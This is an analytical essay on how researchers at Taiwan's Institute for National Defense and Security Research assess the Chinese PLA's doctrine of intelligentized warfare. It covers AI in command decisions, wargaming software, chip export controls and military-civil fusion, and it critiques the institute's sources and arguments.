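# How Taiwan's Institute for National Defense and Security Research (INDSR) analyzes the PLA's doctrine of intelligentized warfare

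## How INDSR reads the PLA's move from informatized to intelligentized warfare

Intelligentized warfare (智能化戰爭) is the Chinese People's Liberation Army's (PLA) term for war in which artificial intelligence, data and computing power shape decisions and unmanned systems do much of the fighting. Chinese military writers treat it as the successor to informatized warfare (信息化戰爭), in which networks link people and weapons but people still make the decisions. The program of building AI into the PLA's equipment, training and command is called military intelligentization (軍事智能化). In 2017, China's leaders ordered the PLA to speed up that program, and foreign analysts have argued ever since about how much real change these terms describe.

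Some of those analysts work at the Institute for National Defense and Security Research (INDSR), a think tank in Taipei. The institute's central text on the subject is *The Development and Challenges of China's Military Intelligentization*, a December 2024 article by Chai Wen-chung and Hsieh Pei-shiue. Chai works in the institute's division for defense strategy and resources, and Hsieh works in its division for cyber security and decision-making simulation.

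### The institute and its sources

INDSR is young and has close ties to the government. Taiwan's defense ministry approved its foundation in March 2018, and it opened on the ministry's former site on 1 May (Ministry of National Defense, 2018). INDSR's website calls it "independent, nonpartisan, nonprofit", but under its charter (*財團法人國防安全研究院捐助章程*, 2018) the ministry put up the endowment of NT$50 million, contributes every year from its own budget, appoints the board, and may remove a director whose conduct in office departs from government policy. According to INDSR's 2025 budget (*114年度預算*), the government was to supply NT$180.55 million of an expected income of NT$190.85 million, or about 95 percent. The institute's main funder therefore has a stake in how seriously people take the Chinese threat, though this doesn't prove that the ministry dictates findings.

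The Chai and Hsieh article appeared in *Strategy and Assessment* (戰略與評估), INDSR's half-yearly journal, which sends submissions to anonymous reviewers. The institute also publishes an annual assessment of Chinese political and military developments and a series of special issues on defense affairs (國防情勢特刊), of which it produced ten in 2023. It published a biweekly bulletin until August 2023, when it merged the bulletin into its online commentary. Most of these publications are free to read, but the November 2025 special issue by Chi Le-yi, Chi Tung-yun and colleagues is marked as restricted reading. That issue opens with an analysis of the PLA threat to Taiwan.

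Chai and Hsieh rely on open Chinese material for their evidence on the PLA, supplemented by some Western and Taiwanese research. They cite *PLA Daily* (the army's newspaper), military journals, press conferences, State Council notices and patents. These sources are good evidence of what Chinese officers argue in print, but much weaker evidence of what PLA units can do.

### Three stages of warfare

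As Chai and Hsieh reconstruct it, the PLA divides modern war into three stages, each with its own deciding factor. In mechanized warfare, that factor is massed firepower. An army combines people, machines and tactics, quickly assembles a large force and directs as much fire as it can at the target, so that the larger force wins. Informatized warfare adds a network of command and communication links that connects the same people and machines and multiplies their effect. In the Chinese account, this step greatly increased the PLA's fighting power but did not change the basic relation between soldier and machine, in which people did the fighting and platforms supported them.

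Citing Wu Mingxi, a chief scientist in China's state arms industry, Chai and Hsieh write that computing power (算力) is the deciding factor in intelligentized warfare. They report that its influence on a war will exceed that of firepower, mobility and information power combined. It is hard to say what evidence would support this, because the three quantities have no common unit and Chai and Hsieh do not suggest one.

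PLA writers expect commanders to work jointly with AI, which in some situations may decide in their place. They expect unmanned vehicles to become, to varying degrees, combatants in their own right (作戰主體) rather than tools. Soldiers would leave the front line and become designers, who put their operational thinking into algorithms and data and load these into the weapons before the battle begins. *PLA Daily* illustrated this in 2019 with a line from the ancient Chinese strategist Sun Tzu about the general who wins in his calculations before he fights. On this view, the side with the better algorithms has largely won before the battle starts.

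### What the official texts say

Three official texts use the new vocabulary, but they do not all refer to the same thing. In October 2017, Xi Jinping called on the armed forces to speed up military intelligentization in his report to the Communist Party's 19th congress. The passage that Chai and Hsieh quote sets out this program but does not mention a new kind of war. That idea appeared in July 2019 in the State Council Information Office's defense white paper, *China's National Defense in the New Era* (2019). In October 2020, the party's Central Committee, at its fifth plenum, called for faster integrated development of mechanization, informatization and intelligentization, and tied this to the PLA's centenary goal for 2027. Chinese writers shorten the policy to "three-way integration" (三化融合).

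The white paper's sentence matters most because Chai and Hsieh say it was the first time the Chinese military used "intelligentized warfare" in an official document. The Chinese text is 「戰爭形態加速向信息化戰爭演變，智能化戰爭初現端倪」. The English version reads "war is evolving in form towards informationized warfare", and then "intelligent warfare is on the horizon". It omits 加速 ("accelerating"), which The Diplomat's *Innovation in the New Era of Chinese Military Power* (2019) restores, with the form of warfare "accelerating in its evolution towards informatized warfare". In both translations, the main clause still describes war as evolving towards informatized warfare, and the Chinese sentence adds only a short final clause saying that the first signs of intelligentized warfare have appeared.

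Chai and Hsieh give those characters a lot of weight. For them, the white paper marks the point at which the PLA's direction was settled, and their conclusion calls military intelligentization the highest guiding principle for building and training the force. Their colleague Ou Si-fu, a specialist on the Chinese military, leaves intelligentized warfare out of a summary of the same white paper. *Review of China's Defense White Papers* (中國歷年國防白皮書之回顧), Ou's survey of all eleven defense white papers since 1995, was written no earlier than February 2021. It reduces the 2019 edition to six points, including the goal of a world-class military by mid-century, the new joint command system and a cut of 300,000 troops. The omission is limited evidence, since Ou had only a few pages for eleven documents and nowhere disputes the concept, but it suggests that Ou considered intelligentized warfare less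 central to the white paper than Chai and Hsieh did.

A Japanese reading from 2019 falls in between. In NIDS Commentary 105, Masaaki Yatsuzuka of the National Institute for Defense Studies, part of Japan's defense ministry, argued that the mention shows "a certain level of consensus" within the PLA about preparing for such a war. But he found it unclear how far the PLA had worked out the difference between intelligentized and informatized warfare, or how deeply it had discussed its response.

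Analysts also disagree about the military strategic guideline, the leadership's top-level statement of the kind of war the PLA must prepare to win. China does not publish it. Yatsuzuka noticed that *PLA Daily* and other outlets began to write of a "military strategic guideline for a New Era" around January 2019, and he thought the Central Military Commission, the party body that commands the PLA, might have adopted a new guideline with intelligentized war in mind. Chai and Hsieh, writing five years later, still give the guideline as "winning informatized war" and say it may change to "winning intelligentized (conditions) war" once China has made progress in AI.

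Their odd bracket has a precedent. Ou records that the 2015 white paper changed the PLA's target from "local wars under informatized conditions" to "informatized local wars". The PLA used a qualifier first and dropped it later, and a repeat of those two steps could help show whether it has settled on intelligentized war. No newer general white paper on defense appears to have replaced the 2019 edition. Xinhua's *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025) presents a white paper on a narrower subject.

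### Why China wants it

Chai and Hsieh find three forces behind the program. The first is China's economic and technical base. They start from Engels's view that nothing depends more on economic conditions than armies and navies, and add that a new technology changes the character of war only after it has spread through both the economy and military affairs and created new ways of working in them. They argue that 5G, big data, machine learning and language processing had advanced far enough by the time China put intelligentization on its agenda. The State Council's July 2017 AI plan aimed for China to lead the world by 2030 and told civilian and military developers to share technology and standards, a policy known as military-civil fusion.

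The second force is the hope of overtaking the United States. China built its early arsenal with Soviet help, lost that help when the two countries fell out in the 1960s, and then copied foreign weapons without mastering the know-how behind them. An army that copies others stays behind because they keep advancing while it learns. Chai and Hsieh see no chance of the PLA overtaking its rivals in mature fields such as mechanical engineering and electronics. But military AI is young, and Chinese writers believe China can start at the same time as everyone else. Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, then head of the Central Military Commission's science and technology commission, called it a rare strategic opportunity.

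The image of a common starting line is somewhat doubtful. Chai and Hsieh themselves note on the next page that the United States, Britain and Russia have been using AI in their militaries for years. Yatsuzuka also found that Chinese discussions regularly cite American and Russian precedents, and that a 2017 *PLA Daily* commentary warned about a 2013 American robotics roadmap and a 2014 Russian plan. Those texts present China as catching up again, though with a smaller gap to close.

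The third force is the PLA's failure, or at least delay, in combining mechanization with informatization. In 2007 Hu Jintao, then party leader, told the PLA to develop the two together. In November 2020 a defense ministry spokesman announced that the PLA had basically achieved mechanization and made major progress on informatization. Chai and Hsieh infer that serious problems remained because he did not mention whether the two had merged. That omission alone is weak evidence, but they also make the stronger argument that no country can afford to give its whole army the newest equipment, so old and new systems serve side by side and often cannot work together. Even NATO, after half a century of common standards, had this problem over Kosovo in 1999, when allied air forces could not handle the volume of battlefield information and struggled to operate with the Americans. A Chinese propaganda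 department handbook of August 2022 also acknowledges that informatization was unfinished.

AI is supposed to break the deadlock. It could give old vehicles and ships a battlefield awareness and precision they never had. In the networks, it could sort large volumes of data and speed up the cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting (the OODA loop). Chai and Hsieh accept rather readily that this can work, but an AI that combines reports from many sensors needs to receive their data in a usable form, which a force with poor interoperability cannot guarantee. The PLA's incomplete informatization therefore gives it a reason to pursue intelligentization but may also delay it.

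### How the PLA expects to win

PLA theorists now talk of intelligence dominance (制智權), by analogy with control of the sea or the air. The idea is that the side with better algorithms, data and cognition controls the war. Chai and Hsieh quote it from a 2021 article by Major General Guo Ming, vice president of the war studies institute at the PLA's Academy of Military Science. Guo treats it as the core of the struggle for control in war and describes the contest as one of "algorithms + data + cognition". Yatsuzuka found the idea in an earlier paper, from February 2019, by Wang Peng, vice chief of staff of the Eastern Theater Command, who wanted AI in the PLA's operations and training as well as in its weapons.

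On the battlefield the theory takes the form of three modes of operation:

- In adaptive operations, weapons that can learn respond to a changing environment by judging, deciding and acting on their own.
- In swarm attrition, large groups of unmanned systems, with a few crewed ones in support, imitate bees or wolves. Most are small and cheap, and they destroy an expensive target by crashing into it or by arriving in greater numbers than it can stop.
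- In synchronized parallel operations, a distributed network joins crewed and unmanned platforms over the whole theater, so that they act at the same time and across levels of command instead of in sequence.

It is unclear who devised the three modes. Chai and Hsieh credit them to Guo in their text, but their footnote cites pages 16 and 17 of a 2020 article by Wu Mingxi. Either the name or the reference is wrong, so the modes cannot safely be quoted as a PLA general's view without checking both originals. The difference matters because Guo is a serving officer at the academy that develops PLA doctrine, while Wu works for the industry that would sell the drones.

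Another idea, "nonlinear amplification", certainly comes from Wu, who lists it among ten effects he expects AI to have on war. He argues that when two unmanned swarms of roughly equal quality meet, fighting effectiveness grows with the square of the numbers, as in Lanchester's equations. He applies a similar rule, Metcalfe's law, to cyberattacks and campaigns to influence public opinion, whose effect grows with the square of the number of connected users. Wu pairs this amplification with "rapid convergence", in which AI focuses all these contests on the target at once and leaves less and less time to respond.

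### What the square law does and does not support

The Lanchester argument is the one piece of this theory that anybody can check with a pencil. Let A and B be the number of drones on each side. Each side loses drones at a rate proportional to the number of enemy drones still firing:

dA/dt = −kB and dB/dt = −kA

The constant k, the rate at which one drone destroys others, is the same for both sides because their drones are of equal quality. Dividing one equation by the other gives A dA = B dB, so A² − B² stays constant throughout the fight.

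When 200 drones fight 100, the larger side has four times the strength, because fighting strength is proportional to the square of the numbers (40,000 against 10,000). By the time the smaller side has no drones left, the larger side still has the square root of the difference, 30,000, which is about 173 drones. It has lost about 27 and destroyed 100. To fight to a draw, the smaller side would need drones that were each four times as effective.

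Chai and Hsieh mention only one condition for the law, that the platforms be about equal. The law also requires every drone to fight from the start, to be able to find and hit any enemy drone, and to switch to a live target as soon as it destroys one. Kill rates must stay constant, neither side can retreat or bring up reserves, and terrain, jamming and ammunition must have no effect.

If the larger side fails to concentrate its drones and sends them in two waves of 100, the first wave and the defenders destroy each other, and the second wave meets no opposition. The larger side still wins, but with 100 drones left instead of 173. Concentration therefore saves 73 drones in this example. This is also the strongest support for Wu's argument, since one would want AI to coordinate a large swarm in real time.

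The law fits swarm attrition much less well. Lanchester's shooters keep firing until someone destroys them, but a drone that blows itself up on its target cannot fire again. A warship is also not the equal of the small drones that attack it, so even the one condition that Chai and Hsieh mention fails here. Wu's square applies to swarms that fight other swarms. Against a ship, the result depends on how many attackers its defenses can stop. If, hypothetically, they can stop 60 in one raid, then 40 drones out of 100 get through, and 140 out of 200. Numbers still matter enormously because they overwhelm the defenses, but after that point each additional drone adds only one hit.

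### A new form of war, or more of the last one

Chai and Hsieh have doubts about the doctrine. They complain that the PLA does not define its terms precisely. In 2018 *PLA Daily* offered six core concepts for understanding intelligentized operations, including "ubiquitous cloud connection" and "brain-machine fusion", which Chai and Hsieh found so abstract that outsiders could hardly tell what the program contains. The PLA's National Defense University held symposia on intelligentized warfare in December 2019 and December 2020, and Chai and Hsieh report that the theoretical work was still going on in 2024. They also found no public sign that China had set up a pilot unit to test the theory and its tactics, though open sources would not necessarily reveal a secret one.

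They most doubt the three stages themselves. They write that intelligentized warfare may turn out to be a new form of war, or that technical, humanitarian, ethical and legal limits may hold it back, leaving it merely an advanced form of informatized war. They see no clear answer yet.

Their own account suggests that the answer depends on whether people or machines make the decisions. They say informatization made armies far more capable but did not change the nature of fighting, because people remained in charge and machines supported them. By that standard, AI that helps a human staff work faster or gives an old ship better sensors still belongs to the second stage, as does much of what China hopes to gain from three-way integration. The third stage would begin only when commanders let machines make decisions that officers now make themselves.

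## AI in PLA command decisions, and where INDSR authors expect it to fail

PLA writers want AI to speed up every stage of the OODA loop, and in some situations to make the decision itself, so that the enemy is always responding to a situation that has already changed. Chai and Hsieh take this ambition seriously but name four obstacles: AI's need for clear rules, the PLA's lack of combat data, its centralized command, and the law. Progress in AI has since weakened the first obstacle much more than the others.

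### From sensor to strike

*A Study of the Transformation in PLA Wargaming* (2026), by the retired Taiwanese colonel Chang Chih-wei, describes how the PLA intends to use AI in command decisions. Chang does not work at INDSR but cites Hsieh repeatedly. First, software recognizes targets in data from many sensors and combines the results into one picture of the battlefield. A second program then tests possible responses against a simulated enemy. Chang writes that this program can assess more than a thousand combinations of tactics within seconds and offer the commander several plans, each with an estimated chance of winning. The commander chooses one, and automated links carry the order to unmanned vehicles and weapons.

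Chai and Hsieh cite Chinese work on separate parts of this chain. The Chinese navy has invited bids for AI that maps the seabed and adds underwater signals to a library of sonar signatures, which would help it identify unknown contacts. In a patent filing, researchers at Xidian University proposed a neural network that assigns weapons to ground targets for a group of drones, because older methods were too slow for such attacks. Neither example shows that the PLA has combined these parts into a working system.

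A soldier at the front decides whether to shoot after seeing a target, while a soldier acting as a "designer" decides beforehand what counts as a target, when to attack and when to break off. This shortens the loop because the weapon does not have to wait for an order during the fight, but the designer has to foresee what the weapon will encounter.

### Learning from simulated wars

Hsieh (2021), in *From Chess to Warfighting*, argues that researchers must show that their AI can win computer wargames before it can help with real command decisions. These wargames are software simulations of combat used to train officers, test plans and generate data for AI. Hsieh traces AI's progress from chess and Go to real-time strategy games, which most resemble wargames. Success in real-time strategy games led both American and Chinese researchers to try AI in military simulations. In a 2023 chapter on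 computer wargames, Hsieh adds that China has its own reason to use them, because the PLA lacks combat experience and hopes that simulated forces can partly make up for this.

One of its tools is Mozi (墨子), a joint-operations wargame that a Beijing company released in 2018. Chai and Hsieh call it the first professional-grade computer wargame made in China. Another is the national wargaming contest, which the Chinese Institute of Command and Control has run since 2017. The first six contests drew nearly 100,000 entries from several hundred military and civilian colleges. The ninth, in 2025, had six events, according to Chang, including one for people working with machines and one for algorithms. The organizer is formally a learned society, but Wang Hsiu-wen, writing in INDSR's 2025 assessment of Chinese political and military developments, found that a PLA air force communications unit chairs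 its council. Wang concluded that its main purpose is to bring civilian technology into PLA command systems.

The best-known Chinese competitor is War Skull (戰顱), from the PLA's National University of Defense Technology. Chang explains that it learns from games between people and from games against itself. In a simulated naval battle at the 2020 contest, its second version defended a fleet against an air attack without human instructions. It divided the work between the ships and the remaining aircraft and used decoys to make the attacker waste ammunition. Chang cites the Chinese military's own website for this account.

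Chang also writes that War Skull took part in Joint Sword-2024, a large Chinese exercise, but cites only an opinion column, which is not enough to establish that PLA commanders have used the system outside a simulation. Chang cites a 2025 chapter on the PLA's wargaming community in which Hsieh notes that military simulations have to cover land, sea and air, at every level from strategy down to engineering, and that no single system can do all of this. So even if War Skull defended one fleet well in the contest, that would not show that it can plan a campaign.

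### Language models on the staff

Unlike War Skull, which chooses moves in a simulation, a language model reads and writes text, so it could summarize intelligence or draft plans for a staff officer to check. INDSR's 2025 assessment includes a chapter by Hsieh and Wu Tsung-han on Chinese models and their military uses. In the same volume, Wang reports that PLA researchers built a chatbot called ChatBIT on Llama, an open model from the American company Meta, and that PLA hospitals have adopted models from the Chinese company DeepSeek for administration.

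Of the two, ChatBIT is closer to a command role. Cheung (2024), in *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications*, reports that it outperformed comparable models in demonstrations of intelligence work, situational analysis and mission support. Haver (2025), in *Artificial Eyes*, judges that the PLA has probably also bought generative AI for intelligence work. Chang, relying on a news report, makes the stronger claim that DeepSeek's model is widely used in Chinese military systems, including for battlefield simulation and decision support. None of this evidence shows a language model making a combat decision. *Review of Military Applications of Foundation Model Technology* (Gao, Shen and colleagues, 2024), from the engineering university of China's Armed Police, lists "human in the loop" among its keywords.

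Hsieh has tried to build such an assistant at INDSR. *Your Own AI Staff Officer* (你的專屬 AI 參謀), Hsieh's 2025 article, identifies three problems: language models invent facts, some refuse to discuss military subjects, and those that run in the cloud may leak secret plans. Hsieh's system therefore runs an open model on a local computer without an internet connection, and it searches a collection of documents before it answers. Hsieh checked its plans partly in a commercial combat simulator. The PLA could build a similar system with open models. Searching documents makes a model less likely to invent facts, but it cannot supply facts that nobody has collected.

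### Problems without clear rules

Chai and Hsieh argue that AI works well only on problems with clear boundaries, clear rules and results that are easy to score, such as chess, and that war is not that kind of problem. Citing Hsieh's 2021 paper, they explain that the builders of a wargame AI have to list the relevant knowledge and rules of inference in advance, so it can handle only situations they anticipated. A real battlefield presents too many situations that they did not.

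This objection describes rule-based software well, but it already described learning systems poorly in 2024. War Skull's designers do not have to write down every tactic, because the program can discover some by playing against itself. It still needs a simulator with fixed rules and a way to score the result, so part of the objection is still valid.

AI progress since then has made much of the rest out of date. The evaluator METR measures AI agents by their time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. The figure was about an hour in March 2025 and has grown rapidly since. Nobody can write down all the steps of such a task in advance, so the model has to plan, notice its mistakes and try something else. Chai and Hsieh's broader statement that AI cannot learn, reason or judge for itself no longer holds.

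That does not mean a model could do a general's job. METR's tasks mostly involve software, where an agent can run its program and see whether it works. A commander cannot rerun a battle, and the enemy is trying to deceive him. A 50% success rate would also be too low for decisions about launching missiles. These are reasons to doubt how reliable AI would be in combat, but Chai and Hsieh's argument was about what kinds of problem it could handle at all.

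Chinese experts had the same doubts. Bresnick (2024), in *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, examined 59 Chinese journal articles from 2020 to 2022 that discuss obstacles to military AI. Twenty came from authors tied to the PLA and 16 from the defense industry. Many of these authors considered AI "weak", suited to specific tasks with clear limits, and unable to handle abstract ideas or make value judgments. Chai and Hsieh took much of their argument from Chinese articles of the same years, so this is not independent confirmation of INDSR's view. Both sets of doubts about AI's general abilities predate the models that METR tested.

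### What an AI could learn about a war

On 5 November 2021, Hsieh suggested in the title of a commentary that online reports of China using AI to complete a wargame of an attack on Taiwan might be exaggerated (網傳「中國以 AI 完成攻台兵推」或有誇大之嫌). The reports probably came from *Harnessed Lightning*, an American study that a Taiwanese technology site had covered two days earlier under a headline about China using AI to wargame an invasion. Chang cites that coverage for the finding that the PLA spends more than $1.6 billion a year on AI systems and equipment, some of it for simulating operations against Taiwan. Buying software for such simulations does not mean the PLA has an AI that has worked out how to win the war.

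Citing the commentary, Chai and Hsieh argued in 2024 that the PLA has had very little chance to collect the kind of data American forces have from real wars and large exercises. Jack Shanahan, a former head of AI at the Pentagon, said American sensors collect more than 22 terabytes of intelligence a day. The PLA could let an AI play against itself in a simulator, or use records from the national contest, but Chai and Hsieh consider such data too "clean" to represent combat. Scenarios from a contest open to the public may also contain mistakes. If the PLA trains its AI on them, or on scenarios from academic studies, the result may be "garbage in, garbage out".

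Suppose a simulator gives each missile an 80 percent chance of hitting a ship, but the true figure is 50 percent. An AI that wants to be at least 95 percent sure of hitting each ship will fire two missiles at it, since the chance that both miss is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4 percent. Against ten ships, with independent shots, the AI would calculate a 0.96¹⁰, or about 66 percent, chance of hitting them all. In a real battle, at least one of the two missiles would hit a given ship only 75 percent of the time, so the chance of hitting all ten would be 0.75¹⁰, or less than 6 percent. A million more games in the same simulator would not reveal the mistake, because every game would use the wrong number.

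This objection therefore applies to better AI too. A more capable model can learn from fewer examples and may detect that a scenario makes no sense, but it cannot deduce how often a Taiwanese interceptor will hit or how a crew will behave under fire if no one has measured these things.

However, the figure of 22 terabytes a day overstates the American advantage. Chang takes it from a 2019 *Breaking Defense* article whose headline calls "dirty" data the Pentagon's AI problem. Most of America's recent combat experience also comes from wars against much weaker opponents, which offer limited guidance for a naval war with China.

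The papers Bresnick surveyed support the objection in more detail. Researchers at the Dalian Naval Academy complained that some military data existed only on paper. Others wrote that exercises lack the intensity of combat and that, because enemies deceive, even real battle data would be hard to label correctly. The papers propose using simulated data, help from commercial firms and methods that learn from small samples. But Wang points out that military data is secret, so civilian firms cannot easily obtain it, let alone clean and label it. Wang leaves open whether this will make military AI less reliable.

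### Who may give the order

The PLA would also have to change how it commands. Chai and Hsieh argue that a faster loop requires new doctrine that lets front-line units act on a machine's advice, or lets unmanned vehicles open fire on their own. Soldiers and machines would then have to train together. These changes would move authority down to the front, but the PLA is used to centralized control.

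This obstacle matters more as AI improves. A staff might need 20 minutes to assess its reports and prepare options, then wait 10 minutes for approval from a higher headquarters. Software that did the staff's work in one minute would shorten the cycle from 30 minutes to 11. After that, even perfect software could save only one more minute, unless the headquarters gave up its right to approve.

Still, Chai and Hsieh may overstate the conflict, and they cite no source for this part of their argument. In their own account of the designer, people behind the lines write the plan and machines at the front carry it out. This could suit a centralized army well, since a general who distrusts junior officers might prefer a machine that follows headquarters' instructions exactly. But if something happens that the designers did not foresee, and jamming has cut the link to headquarters, the machine or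 the officer on the spot must either act without permission or wait.

Chang thinks the PLA's algorithms can already deal with this. In Chang's account, if an attack disables the flagship, the AI transfers authority and rebuilds the chain of command by itself, which would make it harder to paralyze a Chinese fleet by striking its leaders. Chang gives no source for the claim, and an algorithm's behavior in a wargame is weak evidence of what the Communist Party would allow in a war. Bresnick's survey doesn't settle the question either, because it leaves out operational concepts and staffing. Better evidence would be exercises in which Chinese unit commanders regularly acted on a machine's recommendation without first asking permission.

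### The laws of war

Chai and Hsieh also expect law and ethics to restrict autonomous weapons. The laws of war require an attacker to distinguish civilians from combatants and forbid attacks whose expected harm to civilians is excessive relative to the military advantage. Both rules require judgments about intentions and circumstances, which they think AI cannot make well. They acknowledge the counterargument that AI might reduce accidental harm.

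Chai and Hsieh also ask whom a court should hold responsible when an autonomous weapon kills the wrong people. Investigators can trace an order to use an ordinary weapon from the commander to the person who fired. If the weapon is autonomous, the fault may lie with the operator, the designer or the weapon's own behavior, and a weapon that keeps learning may do things its programmers never intended. They compare the problem to a crash involving a self-driving car.

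These problems are real, but they do not mean that the PLA will hold back. As signs of resistance, Chai and Hsieh cite a 2015 appeal by more than a thousand scientists, including Stephen Hawking, and a 2018 pledge signed by 2,400 AI experts, but neither binds a government. They also write that the American and Chinese leaders agreed in November 2023 to bar AI from drones and from the command of nuclear weapons, and they conclude that limits on autonomous weapons are unavoidable.

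The article they cite does not support this. Its *Breaking Defense* headline is about the start of talks on AI risk, with a question about whether nuclear command is a likely focus. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, but their statement did not cover drones. Without the supposed ban, Chai and Hsieh have little evidence for unavoidable limits.

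The PLA may have a more practical reason for caution. Authors in Bresnick's survey feared that unreliable AI could kill civilians, fire on Chinese troops or escalate a crisis, and that it might fight badly. Wu Mingxi, the arms-industry scientist who expects much from swarms, also warns of catastrophe if a combat system surpasses human abilities before its designers have built in controls. Such worries could keep a person in charge of the most dangerous decisions even if no treaty requires it. Despite these worries, RAND (2026), which studied PLA publications and statements up to mid-2025, still describes intelligentization as one of Xi's top priorities.

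## Whether China can supply the AI its doctrine requires

In December 2024, Chai and Hsieh wrote that American export controls would prevent China's military intelligentization from continuing. Their colleague Wang Hsiu-wen (Shiow-Wen Wang in INDSR's English text) has since described a program that keeps growing. The accounts differ partly because Chai and Hsieh start from advanced chips, which China struggles to make, while Wang mostly studies the companies that turn AI into military products.

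### Chips

PLA theory makes computing power the deciding factor in war, so a chip shortage would be a serious problem for the doctrine. Chai and Hsieh date the American technology controls from April 2018, when the US Commerce Department imposed sanctions on ZTE, a Chinese telecoms manufacturer. The controls later grew to cover high-end chips, the software used to design them, and the equipment used to make them. Washington also restricted investment and the exchange of skilled people, so a Chinese firm that lacks an advanced process can no longer partner with or buy a foreign company that has one.

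They conclude from this that the program "will be unable to continue" (將無以為繼) and that the PLA's fighting power will stay the same or decline.

Three pages later they reach a much milder conclusion, that China cannot overturn the American lead in military AI in the short term but the PLA can make up for some of the shortfall. It could aim for "excellence in small circles" (小圈卓越) by concentrating on a few areas of combat, or it could develop new tactics that combine equipment it already has. The two positions are hard to reconcile, since a halted program cannot produce excellence even in a few areas. The article's abstract gives only the milder position, which is also better supported.

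The stronger version is true only if every important military use of AI depends on the chips that Washington blocks. Training a large language model takes thousands of advanced processors, but a drone that has to pick out a ship in a camera image can run a much smaller program on a light, low-power chip. Export controls hinder the training of large models far more than this kind of onboard processing, which covers much of what the PLA wants from swarms.

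Chai and Hsieh also rely on old evidence about China's own chips. They cite a press report from October 2020 that SMIC, a Chinese chipmaker, had produced something close to a 7-nanometer chip without the extreme-ultraviolet machines that export rules keep out of China. They add that most of SMIC's other equipment still came from the United States, and that the chips were expensive and few of them worked.

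Suppose a silicon wafer has room for 60 large processors. If 75 percent of them work, the factory gets 45. If only 30 percent work, it gets 18 and needs two and a half times as many wafers for the same output. The added cost could ruin a company that sells computing power in a competitive market, but an army that needs a few thousand processors and cannot buy them abroad may accept it.

A year later, Wang still found that China could not make advanced AI chips on its own, and that American controls had delayed the AI "brains" of its robots. Huawei has tried to compensate with CANN, software that helps AI programs make better use of its Ascend processors. Wang wants independent tests before comparing CANN with CUDA, the equivalent from the American chip company Nvidia.

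### How a company reaches the PLA

Wang's 2025 chapter on military-civil fusion builds on *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025), a study by Cole McFaul, Sam Bresnick and Daniel Chou from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Wang reports that they examined 2,857 AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded in 2023 and 2024. The contracts went to 1,560 organizations, of which 338 won at least two. If each contract had one winner, those 338 won 1,635 contracts, an average of nearly five each, and the other 1,222 won one each. The PLA therefore seems to buy from many suppliers but to return often to a much smaller group.

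Wang praises the study but notes that it does not explain in detail how civilian organizations obtain these contracts. She illustrates one route with the Chinese Institute of Command and Control, the learned society that runs the national wargaming contest. It has more than 13,000 individual members and 209 member institutions, and PLA Unit 93216, the air force communications unit, chairs it. Its 46 specialist committees cover subjects such as unmanned systems, swarm intelligence and control of the electromagnetic spectrum.

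The society has had military backing from the start, though its registered capital is only 100,000 yuan (about $14,000). The sponsors of its first annual conference, in 2013, included the state arms maker Norinco and departments of the PLA's general staff. Since 2015 the society has held the conference together with the Beijing military expo, an arms fair where about 500 private companies exhibited in 2025.

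In Wang's account, a company that joins the council regularly meets military researchers and state arms makers at the society's meetings. It learns early what the PLA needs, which gives it an advantage when the PLA invites bids. At the fair, it then meets the large state groups, which may buy its technology for their own weapons. In return, the military gets ideas that its traditional suppliers lack.

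Several companies on the council clearly work for the PLA. One makes the Mozi wargame. Another, Shexing of Nanjing, moved into a PLA unit in April 2020 and developed what Wang's table describes as China's first intelligent command-and-control system. A third, Huaru, supplies simulations of joint sea and air operations, but in 2024 it received a three-year ban from military procurement for breaking bidding rules. It was still on the council in August 2025, so membership does not guarantee contracts.

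The chapter does not follow any company from joining the society to winning its first contract, so it does not show which came first. Wang infers that companies on the council must have worked closely with the PLA before they got their seats. If so, the contracts may have led to the seats. A better test would be to match the 209 member institutions against CSET's 1,560 contract winners and check whether membership or the contract came first.

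Wang's list of private companies also includes firms that don't belong on it. One is Datang Liancheng, which she describes in her own table as directly subordinate to China Information and Communication Technologies Group, a state-owned company. Another, an electronics group in Shanxi, dates from 1956 and helped with China's first satellite launch and first intercontinental missile. Such firms are weak evidence of whether the PLA can attract civilian newcomers.

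### Grants for outsiders

A company without connections can apply to the Huiyan Action (慧眼行動), a program of the PLA's Equipment Development Department. In principle, the department issues an open call every six months to universities, research institutes and private companies. Wang gives two funding ceilings:

- Up to 2 million yuan (about $280,000) for an important new technology that still needs development.
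- Up to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) for a more mature technology that could go into equipment within one to three years.

Wang thinks these rewards will encourage companies to move civilian technology into weapons faster. The rewards could pay for a prototype sensor or a better navigation program, but they are far too small to cover training a leading language model. The PLA depends on commercial investors and the wider state budget for that.

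State arms makers have also built up their own AI research. Wang lists seven groups that each set up a dedicated institute between 2021 and July 2022, covering land weapons, ships, aircraft, space and electronics. She finds that their work still follows the arms industry's traditional needs and remains some way from disruptive innovation, so she expects the PLA to rely more on private companies.

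### People

China trains many engineers, but the PLA has to persuade them to work for it. Chai and Hsieh cite a 2021 CSET forecast that by 2025 China would produce twice as many doctoral graduates in science, technology, engineering and mathematics as the United States. In 2018 the Beijing Institute of Technology opened an experimental class on intelligent weapons, with 31 students.

The PLA's researchers used to earn far less than their counterparts in private companies. Some took second jobs, and a few turned to low-level cybercrime. In 2019 the PLA introduced allowances to keep its best researchers, but Chai and Hsieh doubt that these will be enough while private companies offer better pay and careers.

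The PLA also ended its national defense student scheme (國防生) in 2017. The scheme gave scholarships to civilian university students, who trained while they studied and became officers when they graduated. Chai and Hsieh say it ended because of poor recruitment. The PLA now recruits officers directly from universities and hires more civilian staff.

This is good evidence that one way of recruiting had failed, but it does not show how many AI specialists the PLA lacks. Chai and Hsieh give no figures for vacancies or resignations. Much of their material on pay and recruitment comes from a 2021 chapter by Joe McReynolds and LeighAnn Luce about the PLA's cyber workforce, which competes for similar people but does different work.

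They cite the same chapter for the claim that private companies have little interest in military AI. Companies worry about costs and the size of the market, and fear that work for the PLA will damage their reputation abroad or bring foreign sanctions. The fear of sanctions is reasonable. Since 2021, Jingjia Micro, a graphics chip maker on the society's council, has been on the US Entity List, which restricts American exports to listed firms. Still, CSET's 1,560 winning bidders make a general lack of interest hard to believe, even though many were state companies or research institutes.

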